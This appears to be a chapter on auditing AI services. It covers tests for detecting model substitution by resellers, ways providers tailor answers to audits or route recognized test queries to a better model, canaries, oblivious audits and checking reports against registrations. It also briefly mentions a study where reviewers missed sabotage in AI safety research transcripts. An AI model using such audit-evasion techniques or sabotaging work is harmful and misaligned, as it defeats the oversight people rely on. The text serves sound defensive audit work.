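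An average can hide occasional bad behavior, such as one faulty server in a pool, so the second statistic, extreme fidelity loss, is based on separate long runs. Each route generated 20 texts of 500 tokens. For each token, the reference calculated the difference between how surprising the token was and the average surprise implied by the reference's own probabilities at that point. A run's deviation is the absolute value of the average difference over its text, and the statistic describes the largest deviations among the 20 runs.

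| Route | Average fidelity loss | Median run deviation | Largest run deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own service | −0.001 | 0.005 | 0.035 |
| Aliyun | 0.570 | 0.008 | 0.029 |
| Ark | 0.159 | 0.007 | 0.029 |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.188 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| StreamLake | 0.295 | 0.004 | 0.050 |
| DeepInfra | 0.119 | 0.005 | 0.035 |
| DigitalOcean | 0.125 | 0.009 | 0.060 |

All six outside routes differed from the reference by far more than chance would explain, but DeepSeek's own service did not. The routes rank differently on the two statistics. Aliyun had the largest average loss, but its worst run was closer to the reference than that of DeepSeek's own service. StreamLake had the lowest median deviation but the second-highest maximum.

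These results do not show that six companies replaced the model. They cover 12 prompts in one short period, and the saved records omit top-p, a setting that cuts off unlikely words. A different top-p default could change how a model picks digits without any change to its weights. The records also omit the history of retries, an important gap in a study that otherwise keeps everything.

The differences also don't show that users got worse answers. DeepSeek's own service completed 48 of 89 computer tasks, and Aliyun's route completed 45. DigitalOcean's route completed only 33, but 47 of its 56 failures were timeouts, which a slow server could explain.

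The 600 short requests cost about a third of a cent per route. The long runs are more demanding because they need 10,000 requests to the reference for each route.

### How unreadable answers can change the verdict

In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) test a model's memory for obscure facts. They look for questions near the limit of what the reference model knows, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, and keep those it answers consistently, even if wrongly. The auditor then puts these questions to the suspect endpoint and counts how many answers differ from the reference model's stored answers.

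Their software retries badly garbled replies. It then drops any answer that is still missing, unreadable or outside a plausible range, both from the count of mismatches and from the total.

Suppose a fingerprint has 200 questions. When the auditor asks the reference all of them again, every answer is readable and 4 differ from the stored ones. Fang and colleagues would use the 99% upper bound on the mismatch rate, which is 5.7%. The suspect endpoint then gives 176 matching answers, 12 mismatches and 12 unreadable replies. Fang and colleagues would report a difference if a mismatch rate of 5.7% would produce that many mismatches less than 5% of the time.

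| Treatment of the 12 unreadable replies | Mismatches | Chance of at least this many | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 12 of 188 | 38% | Same |
| Count them as mismatches | 24 of 200 | 0.05% | Different |

Dropping unreadable replies makes sense if an honest provider's software adds text that confuses the auditor's program, but it hides evidence if the provider has substituted a cheaper model that can't follow the requested format. The best solution is to give unreadable replies their own category and compare how often each endpoint produces them, as Wu and colleagues do. Suppose there are 12 unreadable replies, all from the suspect endpoint. If both endpoints were equally likely to produce them, this would happen only about 0.02% of the time. The auditor could conclude that the endpoints differ, and could read the 12 replies to find out why.

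Despite this weakness, Fang and colleagues' test detected all 155 substitutions that could save a provider money or trouble, and it raised no false alarms in 16 tests of unchanged models. On six reseller platforms, it flagged 7 of 28 endpoints, including 6 that claimed to serve Claude models.

### Testing choices rather than wording

Many AI agents return only an action, such as a call to a calendar program, with little text to compare. Wang and colleagues therefore give a model 20 tasks, each with several tools that would do the job equally well, and record which one it picks. They keep missing and malformed tool calls in the data as separate outcomes. To calibrate the test, they shuffle the labels showing which endpoint made each choice 1,000 times, recalculating the difference between the endpoints each time.

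Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use five simple prompts that ask for a choice from a list of letters, numbers or colors. They send each prompt 50 times and compare the answers with 1,000 stored answers from the reference. They, too, keep unreadable answers as a category. For each prompt they calculate the probability that a difference this large would arise by chance, then combine the five probabilities, giving the most weight to the smallest.

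| Test | Size of one audit | Results in controlled tests | Cost of one audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 105 to 681 questions, in batches of ten | Detected 155 of 155 substitutions, with no false alarms in 16 tests | Up to $0.67 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 queries | Detected all 630 pairs of different models, with no false alarms in 36 tests | Under $1 |
| Miao and colleagues | 250 queries | Over 99.5% of decisions correct for each of four claimed models | $0.003 to $0.048 |

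These costs leave out the work of building the reference. In all three rows, the substitute answered every query.

The tests differ most in how they react to a hidden system prompt. Wang and colleagues added system prompts to five models without changing the weights. Their own test wrongly reported a different model in 1 of 15 cases, while two earlier tests based on wording did so in 10 and 8 cases. Miao and colleagues' test is much more sensitive to settings, and it rejected GPT-6 Sol every time they gave the model a persona or a long, irrelevant introduction.

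A customer checking whether a reseller is using the right model should prefer a test that is unaffected by the system prompt. The health chatbot's auditor, however, would want a test that detects hidden instructions, because they can change the rate of unsafe answers.

### Detecting a substitute that answers only some queries

A provider can make substitution harder to detect by using the cheaper model for only some requests. Wang and colleagues' test no longer detected GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-4o when the genuine model answered half the queries. Fang and colleagues asked every question twice. In simulations, their method detected cheap substitutes 95% of the time once the substitutes answered between 15% and 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. Substitutes of similar quality had to answer between 22% and 55% of requests to be detected as often.

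Other researchers directly estimate the share of queries answered by a substitute model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) first calculates how many queries an audit needs to detect a given share. In *SLICE*, Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron (2026) produce a confidence sequence for the share, which lets auditors stop early. They tested it on real answers from two Qwen models, mixed in known proportions. Its ranges missed the true share in fewer than 10% of trials, as intended. An ordinary confidence interval, checked after every answer, missed the true share more often.

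These methods all assume that the provider diverts requests at random. If it diverts them based on their content, the estimate applies only to the auditor's queries.

### When there is no reference

Only the provider runs the health chatbot. Even if the auditor could get the underlying model elsewhere, that copy would lack the provider's system prompt, safety filter and tools. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot be used on a closed model without a trusted reference. If the provider supplies the reference, the auditor is still relying on the provider's word.

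The auditor can still check whether the system changed during the audit by sending the same prompts on the first and last days. A large difference in the answers would suggest that it did, and the provider's list of changes should then explain the difference. This check cannot identify the model, and it would miss a substitution that was already in place on the first day.

### When the provider recognizes the test

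A provider that can pick out test queries can send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Tian trained a simple program to detect test queries. It recognized 98% of test prompts of several common kinds and wrongly flagged 1% of real users' requests. If an auditor sent 250 such prompts, about five would reach the cheaper model. The program recognized none of Fang and colleagues' factual questions at first, but 40% after it was given a single example.

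Keeping test prompts secret offers partial protection. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to copy a larger model's tool choices, and it passed on tasks it had practiced but failed on new ones. But a provider that uses the genuine model for tests only has to recognize the type of question, and Wu and colleagues warn that neither secrecy nor fresh wording prevents this.

Tian offers a better defense, in which the auditor talks to the reseller's model as an ordinary customer would. At chosen points, the auditor also sends the whole conversation so far to the official service four times, then ranks the five replies by how closely they resemble the claimed model's style. If the reseller is honest, its reply is equally likely to take any of the five places. If its replies repeatedly come last, a different model probably wrote them.

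The official replies have to continue the same conversation, because a model's style changes as a conversation develops. When Tian used random-number questions and compared the answers with those from new conversations, the test wrongly flagged the genuine Claude Sonnet in 28% of long conversations. When the official replies came from matching conversations and were collected at about the same time, the false alarm rate was 5.6%. After four replies, the test detected 81% of the conversations that a substitute had taken over. It needed 16 official replies, which cost about $0.45 for Claude Sonnet.

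### Comparing audit traffic with customer traffic

The health chatbot's auditor has no official service to compare with, but can use the service ordinary customers get as the reference. The auditor then has to establish whether they got the same service, which doesn't require knowing the model's name.

The registered protocol doesn't include this check, so the auditor registers it separately before sampling starts. The audit uses about the first 1,950 questions in the lottery order. Volunteers ask the next 300 from their own phones and home connections during the same five days. Each volunteer asks only a few questions, so nobody's behavior stands out. Both groups are random samples from the same archive, so the answers should be similar if the provider treats everyone alike. The pharmacists score all the answers together, without knowing who asked which question.

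A comparison of unsafe answers alone can detect only a large difference. If 10 of the auditor's 1,950 answers are unsafe, at least 5 of the volunteers' 300 would have to be unsafe to show a higher rate at the 5% level. If the public's true rate is 2%, four times the auditor's, the volunteers would get that many about 72% of the time. The auditor can get more information by also comparing features that every answer has, such as its length and whether it is a refusal, but the registration has to name these features. The auditor can test whether a difference is larger than chance would produce by shuffling the labels "auditor" and "volunteer", as Wang and colleagues do with their endpoints.

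An auditor who uses a special endpoint needs this comparison even more. The volunteers would then ask their questions through ordinary customer accounts.

The remedy is only partial. A provider may serve customers differently by country, subscription or time of day, and a few dozen volunteers will not cover every case. It may also learn to recognize the helpline's style of question, whoever sends it. If it sends only those questions to a more careful model, the auditor and the volunteers will get equally good answers, while people who phrase their questions differently will get worse ones. But if it sends every dose question to the more careful model, the public benefits too, and the audit correctly measures what the provider claimed.

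## Preventing answers tailored to the audit

Comparing audit traffic with customer traffic can reveal that a provider gave the auditor special answers, but only if the difference is large. Other methods are meant to make special answers harder to give or easier to catch. Meta's handling of its Ad Library, described earlier, shows why auditors need these methods.

In 2024, Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity, so it repeated Japanese regulators' searches for scam ads and deleted what it found. The Reuters report of 31 December 2025, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, quotes internal documents saying the aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months staff were finding fewer than 100 such ads a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent lawmaker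 noted the decline, and Japan did not impose the rule. Meta then built keyword lists for other countries, "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

Meta replied that this was not misleading, because it had removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. It also said user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in a year. The deletions did protect people from those ads. User reports are better evidence of the overall trend than the cleaned-up searches, though the 50% figure comes from Meta.

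Pre-registration and full output retention would not have exposed this. If the regulators had registered their keywords, run every search on the planned dates and kept every result, readers could have confirmed that the regulators did not pick the keywords afterwards or leave anything out. But both safeguards constrain only the auditor, and here the provider changed the results before the auditor saw them. Sealing the keywords in advance would have worked only once, since Meta could read them as soon as the regulators used them.

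### How few answers a provider has to change

Meta had to search and delete for months, but a provider that answers an auditor's queries directly may need to change very little. Godinot and colleagues calculate how little for a fairness audit of a system that gives yes-or-no answers, such as one that approves loans. The auditor compares the approval rates of two groups, and the system passes if the difference is within a tolerance.

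Suppose the auditor sends 400 applications, 200 from each group, and the gap exceeds the tolerance by 0.01 (one percentage point). Changing one answer moves that group's approval rate by 1/200, or 0.005. The provider therefore needs to change only

0.01 / 0.005 = 2 answers

If the two groups differ in size, changing one answer shifts the smaller group's rate more. With only 40 applications from a minority, one changed answer moves that group's rate by 0.025, more than enough to hide the excess.

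The auditor can try to catch such changes with canaries, which are queries whose true answers the auditor already knows, for example from asking them through an ordinary account. Suppose the provider changes m of the n answers and fails to recognize a canary with probability q. Each canary then exposes the provider with probability q × m/n, and the chance that at least one of k canaries does so is

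1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

With two changed answers out of 400 and q = 0.8, each canary has a 0.8 × 2/400 = 0.004 chance of catching the provider. Five canaries would catch it about 2% of the time (1 − 0.996^5), and 100 canaries only about a third of the time.

The formula assumes that the provider is equally likely to change any answer. In the health chatbot's audit, it would change only unsafe ones, which makes canaries far more effective. If the true unsafe rate is 2%, the 1,950 answers include about 39 unsafe ones, and the pass rule allows 12. Suppose volunteers with ordinary accounts find five questions that the chatbot gets wrong every time, and the auditor mixes these in without counting them towards the result. The provider sees about 44 unsafe answers and has to replace 32 of them, or 73%, to pass. With q = 0.8, the provider replaces the answer to any given canary 58% of the time, and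 to at least one of the five about 99% of the time.

However, a chatbot's answers vary, so one safe answer to a canary does not prove tampering. Even if a question drew an unsafe answer in all 20 of the volunteers' attempts, the chatbot might answer it safely up to 14% of the time (the 95% upper bound). The auditor could raise the alarm only if at least three of the five canaries get safe answers. An honest provider would then trigger the alarm at most about 2% of the time, and the cheating provider about 65% of the time.

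### Hiding which answers count

Godinot and colleagues propose an oblivious audit, in which the provider does not know which of its answers the auditor reads. It has four steps:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large set of candidate queries.
2. The provider answers all of them, stores the answers in a table and gives the auditor a digest, which works like a hash and exposes later changes.
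3. The auditor picks a random subset and reads only those answers, using a method called private information retrieval.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from the subset and applies the pass rule.

In private information retrieval, the auditor sends an encrypted list of numbers, with a 1 for the column of the table that holds the wanted answer and a 0 for every other column. The provider can't decrypt the list, so it never learns which column the auditor wants, but it can still multiply the table by the list. Multiplying by 0 removes the other columns, so the auditor gets only the wanted column after decrypting the result.

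Each retrieval is fast once the provider has prepared the table. It took about 0.12 seconds with a one-gigabyte table and about 3.6 seconds with an eight-gigabyte one. The auditor also sees no more of the model's answers than in an ordinary audit, which may matter to a provider worried about trade secrets.

To estimate the benefit, Godinot and colleagues trained models on three datasets: credit-card customers who might default, criminal defendants who might reoffend (the COMPAS data), and Twitter posts that might contain hate speech. They measured the gaps between groups and set the tolerance at half of each gap. They then calculated how many answers a cheating provider would change in order to pass. In the oblivious audit, the auditor read half of the candidate set. These are some of their results with 50 canaries:

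| Data and groups compared | Changed answers, ordinary audit | Changed answers, oblivious audit | Chance of detection, ordinary | Chance of detection, oblivious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit cards, gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit cards, marital status | 14 of 6,750 | 56 of 13,500 | 8% | 15% |
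| Hate speech, language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The hate-speech figures are low because the gap was small and the smaller group made up only 8% of the data.

### Where the gain comes from

The provider changes about four times as many answers in the oblivious audit, but detection depends on the share of answers it changes, and a larger candidate set does not increase that share. In an ordinary audit of n queries, the share is

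(d − ε) × n_min / n

where d is the true gap, ε is the tolerance and n_min is the size of the smaller group. For the oblivious audit, the theorem gives

(d − ε + γ) × N_min / N, with γ = √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)

where N and N_min describe the candidate set. If the smaller group makes up the same proportion of both sets, N_min/N equals n_min/n. A candidate set ten times as large then means ten times as many changed answers among ten times as many.

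The whole gain therefore comes from γ, a safety margin. The provider needs a margin because the auditor's random subset may show a larger gap than the full candidate set does, and δ is the risk of failing that the provider accepts. But the theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to pass with probability 1 − δ, and does not prove that the provider needs that many, although Godinot and colleagues present it as the number their protocol forces a cheating provider to make.

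In all seven experiments by Godinot and colleagues, the margin is larger than the tolerance. For race in the COMPAS data, the tolerance is 0.082 and the margin is about 0.113, so the provider would have to reduce the gap below zero, which is impossible. They instead count the changes needed to remove the whole gap. The tolerance is half the gap, so a provider in an ordinary audit has to remove only half of it. Removing all of it takes twice the share of changes, which explains why the chance of detection roughly doubles when that chance is low.

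A provider willing to accept an 80% chance of passing, the figure used in the experiments, could leave a gap of about 0.065 in the COMPAS candidate set, by a normal approximation. It would then need to change only about 94 answers instead of 156. An audit with 50 canaries would catch the provider about 75% of the time, which is better than the 68% for an ordinary audit but well short of 90%.

The gain is similarly small for the health chatbot. If the provider had to answer all 6,000 of the helpline's questions and the true unsafe rate was 2%, about 120 answers would be unsafe. The provider would have to replace about 94 answers, or 1.6% of the 6,000, to have a 95% chance of passing on a hidden sample of 1,950. If it knew which 1,950 answers counted, it would replace 27 of them, or 1.4%.

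The oblivious audit still prevents the provider from reacting to the auditor's choices. If Japan's regulators could have searched the Ad Library this way, Meta would have had to guess their keywords instead of copying their searches. But the provider knows every candidate query, and it can answer all of them with a more careful model than its customers get. For this reason, the health chatbot's auditor uses only the public website, where audit questions look like anyone else's. An oblivious audit makes more sense if the auditor has to use a special endpoint anyway.

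### When the provider supplies the sample or does the testing

A provider that chooses which records the auditor sees can mislead the audit without changing any answers. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling*, on this kind of manipulation. Suppose a lender approves 60% of applicants from one group and 40% from another. It gives the auditor 1,000 genuine records from each group, with 500 approvals in each, and the auditor finds no gap. If the lender also selects records so that the applicants' ages and incomes look typical, the auditor will struggle to tell the selection from a random one.

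One remedy is to let a public random value choose the sample, as the lottery does for the health chatbot. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, build on this idea in a design where the provider does most of the testing. An interactive proof is an exchange of messages in which an untrusted party convinces a checker that a claim is true, while the checker does only a small part of the work. The simplest version runs as follows:

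1. The provider fixes the model, the program that generates the questions, and the scoring rule.
2. A public random value, such as a later lottery result, determines the questions.
3. The provider runs the model on all of them and publishes every score.
4. The auditor checks that the average matches the claim, then picks some questions at random and evaluates the model on them again.

The number of evaluations each side needs depends on g, the difference between the largest error in the claim that the auditor will accept and the smallest error that the audit has to catch. The provider needs on the order of 1/g² evaluations and the auditor only about 1/g. Suppose the chatbot's unsafe rate is 2% and the provider claims 1% after testing it on 10,000 questions. About 200 answers will be unsafe, so the provider has to publish false scores for about 100 of them to support its claim. An auditor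 who checks 300 answers at random will find at least one false score 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300). The provider must publish the scores before it learns which answers the auditor will check.

Other auditors can reuse the same list, so each of them also needs only about 1/g evaluations. If the questions have to come from real users instead of a generator, the auditor still evaluates only about 1/g answers but has to collect about 1/g² questions. Couteau and colleagues prove that no exchange with the provider can substantially reduce the number of questions collected, except when the rates are close to 0 or 1.

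Human scoring complicates the check, because an honest disagreement looks like a false score. Couteau and colleagues therefore offer a version that tolerates some disagreement. The provider states the total score, then splits it into totals for smaller and smaller groups of questions. At each split, the auditor picks a group at random, until one answer is left to check. They repeat this many times, and the auditor accepts the claim if the two sides' scores rarely differ. The method works only if g is more than twice the average disagreement. If g is one percentage point, the provider's pharmacists and the auditor's must disagree on fewer than 0.5% of answers, which may be unrealistic for medical advice.

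The design also assumes that the provider cannot change the model once it knows the questions. If the provider runs a special model for the audit, the auditor will query that same model and confirm the published scores. Interactive proofs can catch false test results, but they do not prevent tailored answers. The certificate covers only the generated questions, and real users may ask different ones.

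### Proving which program produced the answers

To catch a provider that uses a special model for audits, the auditor needs evidence that ties the answers to one fixed program. Three technologies can provide some of it:

| Method | What it can prove | Cost | What readers still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | A model that the provider committed to earlier produced this answer, or its training followed a stated procedure. The proof does not reveal the model. | The provider has to cooperate and may need much more computing. | Customers get the same model, and the test questions are representative. |
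| Trusted hardware | A protected part of a chip ran a particular program, which the machine's owner could not alter. | The provider has to run the model on suitable chips. | The chip's manufacturer is honest and competent, and customers' queries reach the same program. |
| Encrypted inference with verification | The committed model answered queries that the provider could not read. | The provider has to do encrypted calculations for every layer of the model, and often has to adapt the model too. | Customers get the same model. |

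Godinot and colleagues judged in 2026 that encrypted inference was still too restrictive in practice. Running a neural network on encrypted queries requires at least one multiplication per layer, while their oblivious audit requires one light multiplication for each answer the auditor reads.

Some zero-knowledge methods prove facts about a model's training. One 2023 system proved that a company had trained a decision tree (a model that reaches its answer through a series of simple questions) to meet a fairness condition. According to Godinot and colleagues, a 2025 protocol by Franzese and colleagues verifies fairness on the data a model receives in use. This addresses tailoring more directly because the proof covers customers as well as auditors.

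Couteau and colleagues point out that most of this work proves that a provider carried out a calculation correctly, which is weaker than a statistical guarantee about the model. A provider can still influence the result by choosing the test data or metric. For the health chatbot, a proof could tie 1,950 answers to one model, but it could not show that the helpline's questions resemble those of ordinary users or that the pharmacists scored the answers correctly. The proof would also have to cover the system prompt and safety filter, since the provider can change the answers through either without changing the model.

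Giving a proof only to the auditor doesn't solve the main problem, because the provider could run the committed model for the auditor and a different one for everyone else. The provider could not do this unnoticed if customers' apps checked every answer against the same public commitment.

### Changing the model after the audit

A provider can also answer the auditor honestly and switch models later. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) assume that the new model has to give the same answers to the audited queries, since the auditor could ask those again. They calculate how much the fairness gap could differ between two models that both meet this condition. If the provider's type of model can produce any pattern of answers, the largest possible difference is

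2 − (c₁ + c₀)

where c₁ and c₀ are the shares of each group's possible queries that the auditor asked. An auditor who covers 10% of both groups gets 1.8, on a scale where the gap itself runs from −1 to 1. The audit therefore places almost no limit on what the provider can do next.

The formula depends on how many queries the auditor asked in each group, but not on which ones, so no choice of queries can beat a random sample with the same number from each group. Tests of four types of model on three datasets, with 10% of the data audited, were mostly consistent with this. On the larger datasets, flexible models such as decision trees left far more room for manipulation than simple linear models did, although the effect was weaker on the COMPAS data.

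The theorem concerns what a provider can do after an audit. It does not show that a powerful model can always cheat a black-box audit, although it is sometimes read that way. A random sample still gives a valid estimate of how the system behaved during the audit. But the health chatbot's provider could then store its answers to the 1,950 audited questions and replace the model that answers everything else. Asking the same questions again would not detect the change, so the auditor should draw new ones for any later check.

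Researchers have since looked for ways to detect manipulation during the audit. According to Godinot and colleagues, a 2025 study by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues found that auditors who know something about the correct answers can detect altered ones, as long as the provider does not know exactly what the auditors know. The oblivious audit hides the auditor's queries, which reduces the need to keep that knowledge secret.

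Auditors could also ask to see more of the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested how much this helps, using 1,500 small yes-or-no classifiers. For each query, they paired the model's honest response with a false one, which was its response to a different input. They chose an input that flipped the answer but kept the model's confidence similar. They trained detectors to tell the two apart and measured how often a detector rated a false response as more suspicious than an honest one.

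With only the yes-or-no answers, the detectors did no better than guessing (0.50), however many queries they had. Seeing the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05. Even full access averaged about 0.69. When the task was to estimate a fairness gap from honest answers, internal access helped less than more queries and larger detectors, and its benefit was small. Cen, who defended black-box access with Alur in 2024, now has evidence that black-box access can be enough to measure a rate but too little to detect falsified answers.

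The classifiers had only five input features, and the false responses came with genuine internal data from another input. A provider that forged the internal data might be easier or harder to catch. In a separate test on large language models, detectors trained on one kind of lie scored 0.99 on new examples of it but averaged only 0.67 on other kinds. A detector may therefore also miss a form of cheating that its designers did not expect. The finding that detectors with black-box access did no better than guessing is also limited, because those detectors did not know the true answer to any query, while an auditor with canaries knows the answers to several.

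## Checking the report against the plan and the record

A finished audit has a registered protocol, a run ledger and a published report. These protect readers only if somebody compares them. A regulator, a journalist or a patients' group could do this, mostly without the provider's help.

Suppose a second firm has audited the health chatbot with a larger sample. Its protocol matches the first auditor's except for the numbers. The firm planned to collect 3,000 answers and pass the chatbot if no more than 20 were unsafe. A chatbot with a true unsafe rate of 1% would pass about 3.5% of the time. The firm reports that 12 of 2,940 answers were unsafe, a rate of 0.4%, and concludes that the claim is upheld.

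### Six checks, in order

1. Confirm the registration date. The checker opens the registry's own copy of the protocol, not the copy attached to the report, and compares its timestamp with the first entry in the ledger. The checker also looks for earlier versions and for other registrations of the same audit. Here there is one registration, nine days older than the first question.
2. Match the planned slots to the ledger. The checker repeats the lottery sort and looks up each question. Every slot should lead to an answer or to a reason that the protocol allows, and an entry without a slot is an extra draw. Here the firm sent all 3,000 questions and received an answer to each, but 60 of the answers are not on file.
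3. List the deviations. The checker draws up this list from the protocol and the ledger before reading the report's own list, so that the report doesn't decide what the checker looks for. Here the report mentions "minor storage losses" but gives no number.
4. Recompute the result from the raw outputs. The checker counts the saved answers and their individual scores without using the report's summary tables. Here the count is 12 in 2,940, as published.
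5. Rescore a random subset. New pharmacists apply the registered definition of "unsafe" without seeing the original scores.
6. Compare every registered measure with what the firm published. The protocol promised the refusal rate next to the unsafe rate, but the report omits it. From the ledger, the checker finds 441 refusals, or 15%.

Recomputing the published figure shows only that it follows from the saved answers. Vaccaro distinguishes this from credibility, because a calculation that anyone can repeat may still be one of many that the researchers tried. The checker therefore has to use the registered calculation, even if the report supplies working code for another.

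The number of answers to rescore depends on how many scoring errors would change the verdict. The firm found 12 unsafe answers and its rule allows 20, so the kept answers would fail the chatbot only if the original pharmacists had missed at least nine more. If nine of the 2,928 answers scored as safe are actually unsafe, a random sample of 300 has a 62% chance of including at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95% requires rescoring about 830 answers, which takes roughly 40 hours at three minutes each. A single missed answer would not overturn the verdict, but it would be a good reason to rescore the rest. The new pharmacists should also look at all 12 answers scored as unsafe. A public random number drawn after the firm publishes its scores should determine which answers are in the sample.

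Comparing registered measures with published ones is tedious but feasible. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did it for 67 clinical trials. One researcher listed the outcomes each trial had registered before it began and searched the published paper and its appendices for them. Another checked the list, and a senior academic then repeated the work. If a registry entry had changed, the team used the last archived version dated before the trial. Checking each trial took one to seven hours. The team put all its working sheets online and learned of two mistakes among the 756 discrepancies it had reported.

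A checker can miss a problem even with a complete record. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that reviewers with full transcripts of research projects mostly failed to tell tampered work from honest work.

### Bounding the effect of missing outputs

The second firm's 0.4% leaves out the 60 lost answers. Nobody knows whether they were safe, but the checker can work out how much they could matter by counting them all as safe and then all as unsafe. If an auditor planned N outputs, kept m of them and found k unsafe, the unsafe rate in the planned sample lies between

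k / N and (k + N − m) / N

For the second audit, the lower limit is 12/3,000, or 0.4%, and the upper limit is (12 + 60)/3,000, or 2.4%. The 1% limit lies inside this range, so a reader can't tell from the record whether the claim is true.

The width of the range is (N − m)/N, the share of outputs that are missing. So an audit that has lost more than 1% of its outputs can't show that its planned sample met a 1% claim, even if every output it kept was safe. The second firm lost 2%. The same method works for other measures. For an average score, the checker gives each missing output the lowest possible score and then the highest. For a comparison of two systems, the checker gives one system's missing outputs the best score and the other's the worst, then swaps them.

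These limits describe the 3,000 planned answers. A conclusion about the chatbot in general must also allow for chance, which is the purpose of the pass rule. The rule allows up to 20 unsafe answers and 12 are on file, so the firm could have lost eight answers and still passed the chatbot, whatever they contained. The exact 95% upper bound on the unsafe rate is 0.66% if the checker ignores the 60 lost answers and about 2.9% if the checker counts them all as unsafe.

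Counting every lost answer as unsafe is a harsh assumption. The chatbot would fail if nine of the 60 were unsafe, but that is 15%, compared with 0.4% of the answers on file. Whether that difference is believable depends on why the answers are missing. If a disk failed and destroyed 60 consecutive answers, they were probably much like the others, because the lottery had put the questions in random order. If the 60 are scattered through the ledger and many of the questions concern overdoses, something about the answers may have caused the loss, or someone may have deleted them. The ledger still lists the questions, so the checker can see which pattern applies. The firm may argue for a narrower range, but it should state the assumption behind it and publish the full range as well.

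The checker can sometimes recover the lost answers from the provider's log, which should contain a copy of each. If the ledger still holds the hashes of the lost answers, the checker can use them to confirm that the copies are genuine. The pharmacists can then score the copies, reducing the range to a single figure. Asking the 60 questions again would be a poor substitute, because the chatbot would write new answers that would not show what the lost ones contained.

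### Judging a deviation

Few audits go exactly to plan. Vaccaro accepts deviations that researchers clearly disclose and justify, and Goldacre and colleagues counted an outcome as correctly reported if the paper openly said that it had changed. They did not judge whether the reasons were good. That is sensible when counting breaches of a reporting standard, but a reader who wants to know whether to believe a verdict has to ask three things about each deviation:

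- Did the auditor decide on it before seeing any results?
- Did the report disclose it?
- Does it change the verdict?

To answer the last question, the checker calculates the result both as registered and as the auditor did it. If the two verdicts agree, the deviation matters little. If they differ and the auditor had seen the results before deviating, the registered verdict stands and the other is exploratory. If lost data make the registered calculation impossible, the checker uses the limits above. An undisclosed deviation is worrying even if it is harmless, because the checker found it only by reading the ledger, and other deviations may not appear there.

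*What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (Marincat, 2026) is a good paper to practice on. Marincat trained 60 small systems to do chained arithmetic. Each system called the same language model four times, and each call passed a message to the next. In some systems, a call could read only its own part of the instructions, while in others it could read everything. Marincat wanted to know whether the restriction helps a system solve combinations of operations that it had not seen in training.

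Before generating the random seeds for the task, Marincat fixed the thresholds and the code, published hashes of 38 files and had an independent archive copy the deposit. Among other things, the registered rule for the main comparison required the restricted system to outscore the unrestricted one by at least 20 percentage points in 11 of 12 matched pairs, at two levels of difficulty, and every restricted system to score at least 40%. The restricted systems typically solved all of the new combinations, and the unrestricted ones solved about 15% or fewer. The smallest lead in the 12 pairs was 39 points, and no restricted system scored below 40%.

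The protocol embargoed the final tests until all 60 systems had finished training. However, the software tested each system as soon as it was ready, so 59 of the 60 results existed before the last system was finished, and Marincat looked at summaries of them before the verdict. Someone who sees early results can stop the study at a good moment, drop a system, or retrain a disappointing one. Here the number of systems was on file in advance, Marincat published all 60 results, and only the final version of each system counted. Some systems had to run again after computer failures, and Marincat reports that every rerun followed a logged fault. The reason for each rerun matters because a single restricted system scoring below 40% would have made the main comparison fail, and a rerun could have replaced that score.

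Marincat also corrected the registered paperwork after seeing results. The paperwork listed 1,224 cases for a registered diagnostic test that had 2,448. The error arose because someone had multiplied by two phrasings of each question instead of four. The program that compiled the results stopped when it found the mismatch, and Marincat deposited the correction 33 seconds before the program that calculated the verdict started. The correction is harmless despite the suspicious timing, because the registered specification gives 2,448 regardless of how the systems scored, and neither the training nor the scoring used the wrong number.

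The lost records are harder to judge. Every rented computer had to pass several checks before training began, including one that the restricted systems could not read the hidden text. Marincat did not keep the transcripts, so readers cannot verify that the checks took place. A leak would probably have made the restricted systems behave more like the others, so it is unlikely to explain the gap. Some follow-up tests of the messages between calls also ran more than once. Marincat kept only the copy collected first, so nobody can check whether the others agreed with it. This makes the findings about the messages less secure, but the main verdict did not use those tests.

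Marincat disclosed all of this, and the main result still holds as long as the logged faults were the only reason for the reruns. The study can no longer claim that its author was unaware of the results until the end, and Marincat doesn't claim this. The paper also reports the registered comparisons that failed or were inconclusive.

In Marincat's earlier study, rounding the result would have been a deviation that changed the verdict. The study required a median accuracy of 0.70 on the harder problems and reached 0.6988, which rounds to 0.70 at two decimal places. Marincat reported a failure, and still describes it as one now that the larger study has passed.

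### When an auditor may set a result aside

Drug manufacturers face a similar temptation when a sample fails a laboratory test. Inspectors from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have found firms that repeated a test until the sample passed and then disregarded the failures, a practice the agency calls "testing into compliance". *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022), the FDA's guidance on the subject, is not binding, but it explains binding regulations that require a firm to reject any finished drug that fails its specifications and to keep the original data.

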